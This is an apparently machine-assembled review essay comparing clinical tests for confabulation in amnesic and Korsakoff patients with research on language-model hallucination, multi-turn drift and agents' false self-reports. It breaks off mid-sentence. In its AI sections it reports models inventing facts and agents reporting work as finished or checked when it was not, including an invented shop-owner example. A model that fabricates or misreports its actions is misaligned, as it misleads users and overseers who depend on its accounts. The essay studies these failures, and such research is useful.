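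The number of intrusions separates confabulating patients from the others only slightly better than chance. More than four is abnormal, and four of the nine confabulating patients who took the test exceeded that cutoff, as did five of the 18 others. The patient with the most intrusions, 20, was well oriented and wasn't one of the ten confabulating patients. Rensen, Oosterman and colleagues (2017) found much the same in a larger study, *Intrusions and provoked and spontaneous confabulations on memory tests in Korsakoff's syndrome*. They gave a 16-word shopping list to 51 patients and asked caregivers to rate how much each one confabulated in daily life. The total number of intrusions was unrelated to the ratings. Intrusions that had nothing to do with the list correlated weakly with confabulation (about 0.2), which could be due to chance.

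Answering questions about things that don't exist is an uncommon sign. Three of the seven confabulating patients who took the test answered at least one, and so did two of the 18 other patients. Answering such a question is therefore weak evidence of confabulation, but a patient who says "I don't know" every time may still be acting on false ideas.

Delayed recall of a word list, an ordinary memory test, separated the two groups about as well as the picture task did. Its AUROC was about 0.87, because the confabulating patients remembered even less than the others. Recognising repeated pictures in the first run, digit span and naming items from a category had AUROCs of about 0.6 at best. The groups therefore differed in how much they could recall as well as in whether they confused the past with the present, which makes it harder to say what the picture task was detecting.

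Nahum and colleagues also looked for the best combination of signs. Face errors and the delayed recall score together correctly classified all ten confabulating patients and 89% of the others. The picture task added nothing once the formula included face errors. Adding the scores from the picture and face tasks gives an AUROC of 0.98, as high as that for orientation.

### Circular definitions and small groups

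The high figure for orientation follows partly from how the group was defined. A patient had to be disoriented to count as having behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, so orientation was bound to separate the groups well. The figure would have been informative if the researchers had chosen the ten patients only because they acted on false ideas, and then tested their orientation. Nahum and colleagues regard disorientation as another measure of the same disorder, so they ran a second analysis without it.

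The two reality-filtering tasks aren't part of the definition, so their results are stronger evidence. But scores on both tasks correlate closely with orientation (about −0.8 for each), and the researchers had selected patients partly on orientation. The study therefore can't show how well the tasks would identify a patient who acts on false ideas but knows the date and the name of the hospital.

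The percentages for the combined signs are probably too high, because Nahum and colleagues chose the best combination and tested it on the same 29 patients. A formula fitted this way partly reflects chance features of the sample, so it usually does worse on new patients. Ten of the 29 had also taken part in the group's earlier study of a similar face task, so the result isn't a fully independent confirmation of that study.

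The groups are also too small to rank the best signs. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for the picture task is about 0.75 to 1, which includes the values for orientation and the faces. The range for intrusions is about 0.4 to 0.9, so they could be anything from a useless sign to a good one. The evidence against intrusions comes as much from the 51 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome as from this table.

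### The choice of comparison group

Specificity depends on which non-confabulating patients a study includes. In Schnider and colleagues' 1996 study, temporal context confusion (TCC) completely separated confabulating patients from other amnesic patients, so the right cutoff gave a specificity of 100%. These other patients had various kinds of brain damage.

In a harder comparison, Gilboa and colleagues gave the picture task to eight patients who had had the same kind of aneurysm as confabulating patients but didn't confabulate. Six of the eight scored as high as the confabulators, so a cutoff low enough to catch the confabulators would have a specificity of only 25%. If a ward had equal numbers of confabulating and non-confabulating patients of this kind, and the task caught every confabulator, only about 57% of the patients it flagged would be confabulating.

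Nahum and colleagues, like Schnider, suggest that differences in the severity of memory loss may explain the discrepancy. This is plausible, but it would mean that the task only works among patients whose memory is about equally bad. Or the task may detect a kind of brain damage that these aneurysms often cause, whether or not the patient goes on to confabulate. In either case, a high TCC score isn't enough for a diagnosis.

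Orientation is a better sign when the patients' brain damage has the same cause. Nine of Nahum's patients had a ruptured aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery, near the base of the frontal lobes. The four who acted on false ideas got between 5 and 12 orientation questions right, and the other five got between 16 and 18. Nine patients are very few, and the problem of definition remains, but the separation doesn't come merely from comparing patients with different injuries.

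Disorientation is a less reliable sign of confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) summarises two groups of 16 patients, all of whom had been disoriented in time at some stage. It also describes a 62-year-old schoolteacher who had confabulated on admission. After three months without alcohol he no longer did so noticeably, but he still didn't know where he was or what the date was. A doctor who relied on orientation would have wrongly identified him as confabulating. Disorientation is probably a good sign only in groups where most patients with memory loss know the date, like Nahum's.

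Nahum and colleagues also mention a few patients who are disoriented, fail both reality-filtering tasks and behave as if they weren't in hospital, but hardly speak, so they produce no false stories. These patients would count as false alarms for confabulation, although their grasp of reality is clearly impaired. The researchers warn that their results might not apply to patients with degenerative or psychiatric disorders.

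### The Confabulation Battery

*A longitudinal study of confabulation* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2016) describes the Confabulation Battery, a set of 165 questions designed to measure confabulation. It has 15 questions in each of 11 areas, including the patient's own past, orientation, word meanings, historical events and plans for the future. In two of the areas the right answer is "I don't know", as when patients are asked what they did on March 13, 1985.

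Raters must distinguish confabulations from ordinary mistakes. On questions about time, a wrong year counts as a confabulation only if it is off by more than five years, and a wrong hour only if it is off by more than four hours. On other questions, small distortions count as errors and large discrepancies as confabulations. Dalla Barba and colleagues concede that this is arbitrary, because no acceptable external criterion exists. Their four raters agreed on every answer, which shows that they applied the distinction consistently, but not that it was correct.

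The study followed 13 severely confabulating patients for an average of a year. They gave 471 confabulated answers (about 22% of all answers) at the first testing and 396 (about 18%) at the second, a decline that wasn't statistically significant. Patients who had confabulated in answer to a question did so again 45% of the time when asked the same question, and 73% of those repeats were the same type of confabulation, such as mistaking a habit for a single event. An examiner therefore can't treat a story as true just because the patient later tells a similar one.

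The comparison group in this study was healthy people, who confabulated only sporadically. *The confabulation battery* (Dalla Barba, 2018) also presents scores from healthy people, collected internationally. A clinician can use these scores to judge whether a patient's answers are abnormal, but not whether the battery separates confabulating patients from others with memory loss.

*Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools* (Heirene, John and Roderique-Davies, 2018) reviews a study that compared 28 people with Korsakoff's syndrome to 24 heavy drinkers with milder cognitive problems. Only one of nine scores from a test battery differed significantly between the groups. That score came from personal questions to which the right answer is "I don't know". The groups differed on it by 0.66 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68 if the scores follow a bell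 curve.

The study may understate how well the battery works. It treated the patients with Korsakoff's syndrome as the confabulators and the drinkers as the non-confabulators, but not everyone with Korsakoff's syndrome confabulates, and some of the drinkers may have done so. Misclassifying patients would make a good test look worse than it is.

### The Nijmegen–Venray list

The same study introduced the Nijmegen–Venray Confabulation List, a set of 20 questions that a caregiver answers about the patient's everyday behaviour. They cover, for example, how often the patient confabulates without being asked anything and whether he or she waits at the door for a visitor who isn't coming. The caregiver answers each question on a five-point scale, and the whole list takes five to ten minutes. Unlike a test that the patient answers, the list can pick up unprompted confabulations, and it doesn't tire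 the patient.

The list separated the two groups better than the battery did. The difference in total score was 1.06 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.77 on the same assumption about the scores. Its questions also have good internal consistency. Agreement between two caregivers rating the same patient was 0.79 for the total score, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.50 for provoked confabulations in the patients with Korsakoff's syndrome.

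Heirene and colleagues point out that the raters knew each patient's diagnosis. A caregiver who knows that a man has Korsakoff's syndrome, and that such patients typically confabulate, may be quicker to call a doubtful story a confabulation. Two caregivers with the same expectation would then agree because of it rather than because of what the patient said. This bias could increase both the difference between the groups and the agreement between the raters, and the study provides no way to estimate by how much.

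Among the patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, the list's total score correlated only weakly with the number of confabulations on the battery (0.17). It correlated better with scores on a short test in which patients make up a story from five picture cards and later recall it (0.51). One explanation is that the battery records answers in a half-hour interview, while the list covers behaviour on the ward. A patient could do badly on one and well on the other, as Nahum's patient with a single false answer suggests.

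Rensen (2021) later tested the list's structure on a much larger group, using ratings of 252 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome from a specialised clinic and four nursing homes in the Netherlands. Factor analysis, which groups questions that tend to get high or low scores together, produced four clusters: provoked confabulations, spontaneous confabulations, the severity of spontaneous confabulations, and a distorted sense of reality. The revised list no longer has a total score because no single factor lay behind all the questions.

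The question of whether the patient tells coherent or rambling stories didn't belong clearly to any cluster, and the revised list leaves it out. Whether the patient can be corrected went together with how often the patient confabulates, although the printed version of the revised list places it under provoked confabulations. Acting on false ideas went together with claiming to have visitors or appointments that don't exist, which fits Schnider's description of behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. Rensen acknowledges that the questions were chosen to capture the difference between provoked and spontaneous confabulation, so it isn't surprising that the analysis found a difference.

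All 252 patients had the same diagnosis, officially named "amnestic confabulatory type". The study included no patients without that diagnosis, so it can't be used to calculate the list's specificity. It organises the list better as a description of confabulation, but it doesn't show that the list can distinguish confabulating patients from others with memory loss.

### Someone has to know the facts

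Kopelman gave the Confabulation Battery to a 61-year-old man he calls C. C said that his brother had moved abroad and that they hadn't met in ages, but the brother visited him every week. C also said that he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster, which had been true many years earlier. Both answers were plausible, so an examiner who had only C's answers would have had no reason to mark them as false.

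The instruments rely on someone who knows the patient. Dalla Barba and colleagues count an answer about the patient's past as correct if it matches what relatives say. A caregiver who knows the patient well answers the questions on the Nijmegen–Venray list. One is whether the patient reports visitors who never came, which only someone who knows about the visits can answer. The caregiver also judges whether a stranger would believe the patient's stories.

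Answers about the future cannot be checked against events that have not happened yet, so Dalla Barba and colleagues compare them with the patient's present situation. One patient, in hospital and using a wheelchair, said he would be going to work the next day. The examiner could call this a confabulation without consulting anyone, because the hospital setting and the wheelchair were visible evidence against it.

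The examiner also knows the date, the city and the floor, so can mark answers to orientation questions at once. In the two reality-filtering tasks, the examiner knows which pictures have repeated and where the disk has gone. All six signs in the AUROC table depend on comparing the patient's responses with facts of this kind, rather than on how the patient talks. When there is no relative to ask, an examiner can still use orientation questions, tasks with known answers, and questions that nobody should be able to answer, although these would not detect a false but ordinary story about a brother.

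## How do language models come to state things they have no source for?

A model can invent a fact in the first sentence of a session. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, when Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

### Why training rewards guessing

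In pretraining, usually the first of two training stages, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Much of that text follows patterns the model can learn, such as spelling, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from such patterns. The model can learn that a date follows "she was born on", but if it has read nothing about the person, no date fits better than another.

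Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if the training text contains no mistakes. They compare writing a statement with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid when half the candidates are valid and half are random errors. A language model can do the judging if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that

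writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

Here V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures the error in the model's probabilities, which is usually small after pretraining. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If nothing in the training text distinguishes the right date from the others, the judging error can approach one half, and the lower limit on the writing error then approaches 100%.

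For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to make up at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would not make up any, but it would be very bad at predicting text, which is what pretraining trains models to do.

In the second stage, developers adjust the model to make it more useful and often to make it invent less. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against the goal of inventing less, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores higher than declining to answer. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and declining would be better. Kalai and colleagues therefore want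 to change the scoring of the main tests rather than add more tests for hallucination.

Human raters can make the problem worse. Many developers train models on people's choices between answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

How a model processes names may partly explain why it guesses at one question and declines another, a difference that incentives don't account for. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found patterns in models' internal activity that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film. By manipulating these patterns, they could make a model refuse questions about things it knew or invent facts about things it didn't.

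Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A group of features (internal patterns that respond to a particular concept) is active by default and makes the model say it lacks the information. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default stays active and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

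The same thing can happen without any interference if the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Such experiments needed unusually strong interventions, so the researchers have probably found only part of the mechanism.

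Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluHard* that models declined to answer more often when asked about artworks and papers that don't exist than about real but obscure ones, which fits this account. A real but obscure title probably appears somewhere in the training data, which may make it familiar to the model without supplying the answer.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining in ten smaller open models. Just before writing its first word, a model assigns a score to every possible next word. The researchers took the highest score for a word that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score for a word that begins a refusal, such as "Unsure". A positive difference indicates that the model will answer, and this matched what the models did 97.6% of the time.

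The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models' internal activity did reflect that they were unanswerable. But it was still positive for an average of 27% of those questions. The components that favour answering act early in the model's processing, while those that favour declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the outcome. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, declining is the default and recognition overrides it. The discrepancy could come from the models or the methods. In either case, a model that doesn't have the answer may still give one because something else about the question favours answering.

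### One claim through five turns

Because a model continues from its own earlier answers, a guess can spread through a session, as an invented example shows.

1. A shop owner uploads a supplier's contract and asks how long the supplier has to deliver. The contract only says "promptly". The model answers that the limit is 14 days, a common figure in such contracts.
2. The owner adds a list of 20 orders and asks which were late. The model picks out the six that took more than 14 days.
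3. The owner asks for advice on what to do next. By now the software has replaced the earlier text with a summary, which records a 14-day limit and six late orders. The contract is gone, and the model advises a formal complaint.
4. The owner asks for a letter. The model writes that the supplier has repeatedly broken the 14-day limit in clause 7. The clause number is also invented.
5. The owner asks whether the model has checked the limit. It replies that it compared the letter with the contract and found them consistent, although it made no such comparison.

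One made-up number has led to a false count of late orders, a complaint, a false citation and a false report of a check. The six orders did take more than 14 days, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The model could have recovered at any point, as Claude Mythos 5 did when its user asked for proof.

### An early guess becomes a premise

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user supplies the details of a task bit by bit. They took 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages.

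Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the details of a task arrived over several messages than when they arrived all at once. Sending the same pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so splitting the details lost little information. Over ten runs of each task, the models' best runs scored 16% lower, and the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often gave a full answer too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and kept relying on that answer after the real details arrived.

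The study scored the quality of the final answer and didn't check whether the model had invented anything, so 39% isn't a rate of ungrounded generation. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a loss of ability. If they are right, the early assumptions have a different cause, but the model still builds on them.

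The drop isn't inevitable. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer a task split across messages as they would answer the complete one, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that the drop persists even when models can look up documents, though at least one model keeps nearly all its single-message performance.

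In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own earlier answers hurt its final score. They gave the split tasks to five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, then replayed the finished conversations with every earlier answer replaced by "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so on average the earlier answers did little harm.

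The researchers next took 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with full instructions, and replaced its earlier answers one at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. That figure probably overstates how often an earlier answer caused the poor result, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and a rerun can turn out better by luck. But in a control experiment with one of the models, replacing an answer helped more than rerunning the conversation unchanged, so a single earlier answer can make the result significantly worse.

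*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a real case in which Claude Fable 5, during a long session about a research paper, gave accurate tables of results alongside three invented claims about how the study worked. It misdescribed what one script did, wrote that the paper had no instrument of a certain kind, and ranked the attacks a hostile reviewer might make based on an experimental structure it had never checked. After the user noticed inconsistencies, the model checked the documents and admitted the inventions. *Clean Scores* reports no sign that the session's length had impaired the model's use of its context, so an unchecked premise may have been enough to produce the errors.

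Models can also treat a user's guess as a premise. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a model first declined to answer and then received a suggestion. The models adopted wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones, at rates of up to 50%.

### When the source drops out

Once a summary replaces a session's history, the model can no longer use anything the summary left out, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains. In the formal version given in *KVMem* (2026), two different histories, H1 and H2, can produce the same summary, C(H1) = C(H2), and the model then can't reliably answer later questions about how they differ. In the shop owner's session, a contract with a 14-day limit and a contract without one could both have led to the summary "14-day limit", so the model can't tell from the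 summary which contract the owner uploaded.

Writing the summary requires predicting which details will be needed later in the session. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) observes that exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions are lost first. For example, a summary may record that a cancer drug works against several related proteins but omit the measurements of how well it works against each. Tools also differ in how much information they give the model about the loss. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes one tool, Pi, that opens the new context with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation.

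Some chat systems drop the oldest messages. In *Closed-Loop Confabulation in Long-Context Conversational AI*, Gaskin and Claude (2026; Claude is the AI model) point out that a model's paraphrase of a user's message is newer than the message itself, so it stays in the context window longer. Once the message is dropped, the paraphrase is the only record of what the user wrote, and the model may cite it as the user's own words. This is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements of how often it happens.

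Summarising a conversation doesn't always make a model worse at using evidence from earlier in it. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested this ability before and after a summary. Leading commercial models were fairly stable. Two small open models declined sharply as the conversation grew and partly recovered after the summary, but a larger one kept getting worse.

A model can also answer incorrectly when the source is in its context. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya sort memory errors into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. They tested Qwen3-32B on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about past conversations, and it answered 24.9% correctly. In an omission, the model admits that it couldn't find the information. The errors they call confabulations occurred even when the right answer was in the context window, so better retrieval could reduce omissions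 but wouldn't fix the confabulations. Three annotators agreed closely on the labels (0.91, where 1 is perfect), but the results come from one fairly weak model and don't show how common these errors are in current models.

### Reports of work that never happened

Agents also make claims about their own actions. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts tool use as fabricated only when the agent obtained no output from any tool but its final answer claims an action or result that depends on one. The false check at the end of the shop owner's session fits this definition.

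More often, an agent has done some work and claims too much for it. In Zhang's analysis of unfaithful reports by coding agents, 235 claims (69.3%) overstated success, and the largest group of these, 110, presented unfinished work as complete. After its code passed 225 tests, one agent uploaded it and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the main project, and the request it was supposed to update was linked to a contributor's separate copy. In another 56 claims, agents treated an intermediate step or a limited check as proof that a feature worked. These agents often had good evidence for a narrower claim.

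Users fairly often complain that AI agents claim actions they haven't performed. This complaint appears in 679 (10.3%) of the user reports of agent failures classified in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misbehaviour. Both percentages are shares of known failures, so they don't show how often an ordinary session contains a false report.

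Rates can be much higher for AI agents that do research. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites the MLR-Bench benchmark, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also warns that nearly all such evidence rests on expert review or a single AI judge, and that no known study checks the verdicts claim by claim against independent human labels.

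### More errors per claim, or just more claims?

A longer session will contain more ungrounded claims even if the model is equally reliable throughout. Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are ungrounded at every turn. On average, ten claims will include 0.2 ungrounded ones, and 100 will include two. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, for ten claims and 87% for 100. If early errors also cause later ones, the rate per claim should rise as the session continues.

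Fan and colleagues' benchmark, HalluHard, measures the hallucination rate per claim. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another AI model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. Outside coding, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge samples up to five claims from each answer, retrieves the sources and checks whether they exist and support the claim. For coding, the judge checks whether an answer contains any nonexistent package or function.

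| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These rates are far higher than those in Anthropic's sample of everyday use. Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, and their judge counted a claim as hallucinated if the source supported only part of it. Many of the failures are therefore less serious than an invented source. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 got the reference wrong for 7.0% of its claims about research, but the cited work failed to support 29.5% of them.

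In the legal, research and medical questions, the error rate per claim rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, but only about 4% to 20% of the false references in the first answer reappeared in later ones, depending on the model, so direct repetition can explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since the model that wrote them had instructions to be specific. In coding, the share of answers with an error fell over the turns because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes. The kind of question asked later seems to matter as much as the number of turns.

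A model's hallucination rate can fall while its total number of hallucinated claims rises. When Fan and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on the legal questions, its rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%. But its answers yielded 1,454 claims to check, up from 1,184, so the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 547 to 651.

Other studies also find that models do worse in later turns, but they don't separate invented statements from other errors. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score for answer quality fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 after the first turn. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight-turn coding tasks. In 40–73% of the tasks, depending on the model, code that had worked stopped working, and later turns rarely repaired it.

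Pendyala's *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers* found that failures in older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chats came in runs. One failure may cause the next, but a difficult topic that lasts several turns would produce the same pattern.

Two benchmarks measure more directly how an error spreads. *MM-Snowball* (2026) uses six-turn conversations about images, in which a false detail affects later answers, and the effect is clear in the middle and later turns. *DialFork* (2026) takes 2,134 dialogues in which an assistant follows a set procedure and makes the assistant depart from it at one of four points. Researchers therefore know where each error began, whereas in ordinary transcripts they usually have to guess.

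The newest models tested in HalluHard date from late 2025, and some newer ones do well on a simpler test. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani gives models a long document and asks about a measurement that isn't in it. In scores from August 2026, Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, avoided inventing evidence 100% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. But the test doesn't involve a conversation, so a model could do well on it and still build on its own mistakes in a long session.

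### Reminders during a conversation

If models go wrong because they rely on early assumptions instead of the facts, restating the facts should help. Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on four of their tasks. The model scored 93.0 when it received the full instructions at once and 59.1 when the details arrived in pieces. A final message that restated all the details raised the score from 59.1 to 76.6. Restating the details so far at every turn raised it only to 65.3, though this approach is more realistic because a user rarely knows which message will be the last.

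The model scored 90.9 when the complete list of details was the only message, but about 14 points lower when the same list followed an earlier conversation. This suggests that the earlier conversation itself hurt the model's performance, and that restating the facts doesn't fully undo the effect.

In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran a small pilot on a related problem, in which a model increasingly endorses a user's unsupported beliefs. They wrote nine fictional users and ran a 12-turn conversation with each under three conditions, for a total of 27 conversations. In one condition, called periodic grounding, they repeatedly prompted the model to keep to what the evidence supports. In another, they gave the model a safety-minded role once, and in the third they did not intervene. AI judges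 then scored how far the model had confirmed the unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with doing nothing (95% range 0.32 to 0.73). The difference between periodic grounding and the single instruction was only 0.03 points (95% range from 0.20 in favour of periodic grounding to 0.18 against it). The pilot therefore provides no evidence that repeating the prompt helps, although nine fictional users are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

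The judges didn't see the prompts, but the model's wording may have revealed the condition. A simple classifier identified the condition from the text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, so the judges may have partly rewarded a cautious style. The pilot also didn't test whether reminders reduce claims that the model itself invents, such as the shop owner's 14-day limit.

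## How far does the comparison between patients and models hold?

Patients and models can behave alike for different reasons. If only their behaviour is alike, clinicians' methods for testing a sign of confabulation may still be useful for AI, but a sign that works because part of the brain is damaged may not work in models.

### Checking what comes to mind

According to most theories of confabulation, patients fail to check what comes to mind. A model can check at two points. Before it starts to answer, its internal activity favours either answering or declining, and once it has written something, it can reread and correct the draft.

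Claude 3.5 Haiku's check before answering is somewhat like the reality filter, which acts before a person recognises what a memory is about. Familiarity can mislead both, as it did the patients in the picture task and Haiku when it answered the question about Andrej Karpathy. But their defaults are opposite. Schnider holds that the filter treats a thought as real unless a signal marks it as not belonging to the present. The patient lacks that signal, so nothing stops the false idea. Haiku declines to answer unless recognition suppresses the refusal, and it gives a false answer when recognition wrongly suppresses it.

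Rereading a draft is closer to the deliberate checking in Moscovitch and Gilboa's theory. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) suggests that models often check whether they have enough information to finish a task, rather than whether that information is supported. They tend to notice when a problem lacks information they need. But if the prompt supplies an unsupported value that lets them finish the task, they usually use it, while ignoring equally unsupported statements that don't help. The clinical theories don't predict that patients would treat useful and useless statements differently, so the likeness here is only in behaviour.

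### Mistaking the past for the present

A long session can contain several versions of the same fact, such as a price that has changed three times. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models long lists that repeatedly updated the values of 46 categories. "Visual art", for example, might be impressionism at first and baroque later. The models' average accuracy in giving the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300.

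The model's wrong answers resemble those of patients in the picture task, who wrongly accept pictures they saw in the earlier run. In 56.1% of the errors the model gave an outdated value from the right category, and in another 42.5% it gave no value. Only 0.2% of the errors were values that appeared nowhere in the list. *Unable to Forget* (2025), an earlier study of the same effect, also found mostly outdated values, though the share of invented values grew as the number of updates increased.

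The mechanisms look different. Confabulating patients fail after a single earlier run, whereas most models cope with a few updates and fail after many. Healthy people usually have the opposite problem in comparable tasks, in that new information disrupts their memory of the old. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that a standard language model uses every stored item whenever it chooses a word, and nothing selectively shuts out the items that no longer apply. The model can still give an old item very little weight. On this view, models lack a filter altogether rather than having a damaged one. Some manage well without it. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly as good at giving the latest value as the first, while OpenAI's o1 was among the best at giving the first and among the worst at giving the latest.

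An outdated value has a source in the session, so it isn't an invention in the ordinary sense, and so a monitor that only checks whether a figure appears in the transcript would pass it.

### Habits and common patterns

Confabulating patients often report a routine as if it were a single event. Models can similarly replace a particular detail with a more common one. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) describes models that replace an invented term with a real one without saying so. For example, when asked about the invented term "deathinducing excitation", a model may explain the real "death-inducing signaling complex".

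In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave models a pair of words and asked them to repeat the second. One small model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote a different word 63.2% of the time when it did the whole task in one turn, and 10.4% of the time when the steps came in separate turns.

In Dalla Barba's account, patients can no longer reach the particular memory, but the word Gemma had to copy was still in its context window. Closely related words make people more likely to falsely remember words they never saw, but they made the models slightly more accurate at copying. A fact the model never learned, such as Kalai's birthday, fits the clinical account better. Even then, the model draws on patterns in other people's writing, whereas the patient draws on a habit from their own past.

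### Telling one's own words from a user's

Some confabulating patients later remember experiencing things they had only talked about. A model does something similar if it treats its own guess as a fact from the user. Ranjan and colleagues designed their study to test whether models can tell their own guesses from what the user told them, an ability psychologists call reality monitoring.

For half the word pairs, the user supplied both words and the model repeated the second. For the other half, the user supplied only the first word and the model made up the second. The model then had to judge whether the second word had come from the user or from itself. The researchers tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, as well as Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

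When this question came straight after the pair, all six models identified their own words every time. They did worse with the user's words, mainly when they had miscopied them. Llama 3.3 identified 94.4% of the user's words correctly when the steps came in one turn and 100% when they came in separate turns. Gemma 3 12B identified only 47.9% correctly with separate turns, even though it copied most words correctly in that condition.

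In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about them. In half the runs, they were told after each answer whether it was right.

| | User's words | Model's own words | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

The models barely beat the 50% expected from guessing, and feedback didn't help on average. Without feedback, they tended to attribute words to the user, including words they had produced themselves. Healthy people have the same bias in similar tasks but score well above chance. Llama 3.3 did much better than the other models. After adjusting for any preference for one of the two answers, its results without feedback correspond to roughly 84% accuracy for ten pairs and 79% for 20. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama 4 is larger but did no better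 than smaller models on several measures.

These failures are surprising because the transcript records who supplied each word. The cause may be partly technical, since the researchers left the context window at their software's default length and some models may have lost the beginning of a longer run. All six models are also well behind today's leading ones.

Poor source monitoring isn't specific to confabulating patients, so even if leading models did equally badly at it, that wouldn't make them resemble those patients in particular.

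A model can also rely on its own earlier text without mistaking where that text came from. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model classify 729 replies by GPT-5.2 to messages from real conversations. It judged that 104 of them (14.3%) had been spoiled by something from an earlier reply, which in 27 cases was a false fact.

When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text, none of the problems they retested remained. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a false fact can't carry over from a reply that no longer contains it. One of the new answers is more revealing, because in it GPT-5.2 treated the inserted text as its own, apologising for its "earlier replies" and calling them "unrelated garbage text".

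*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the harm as a general inequality:

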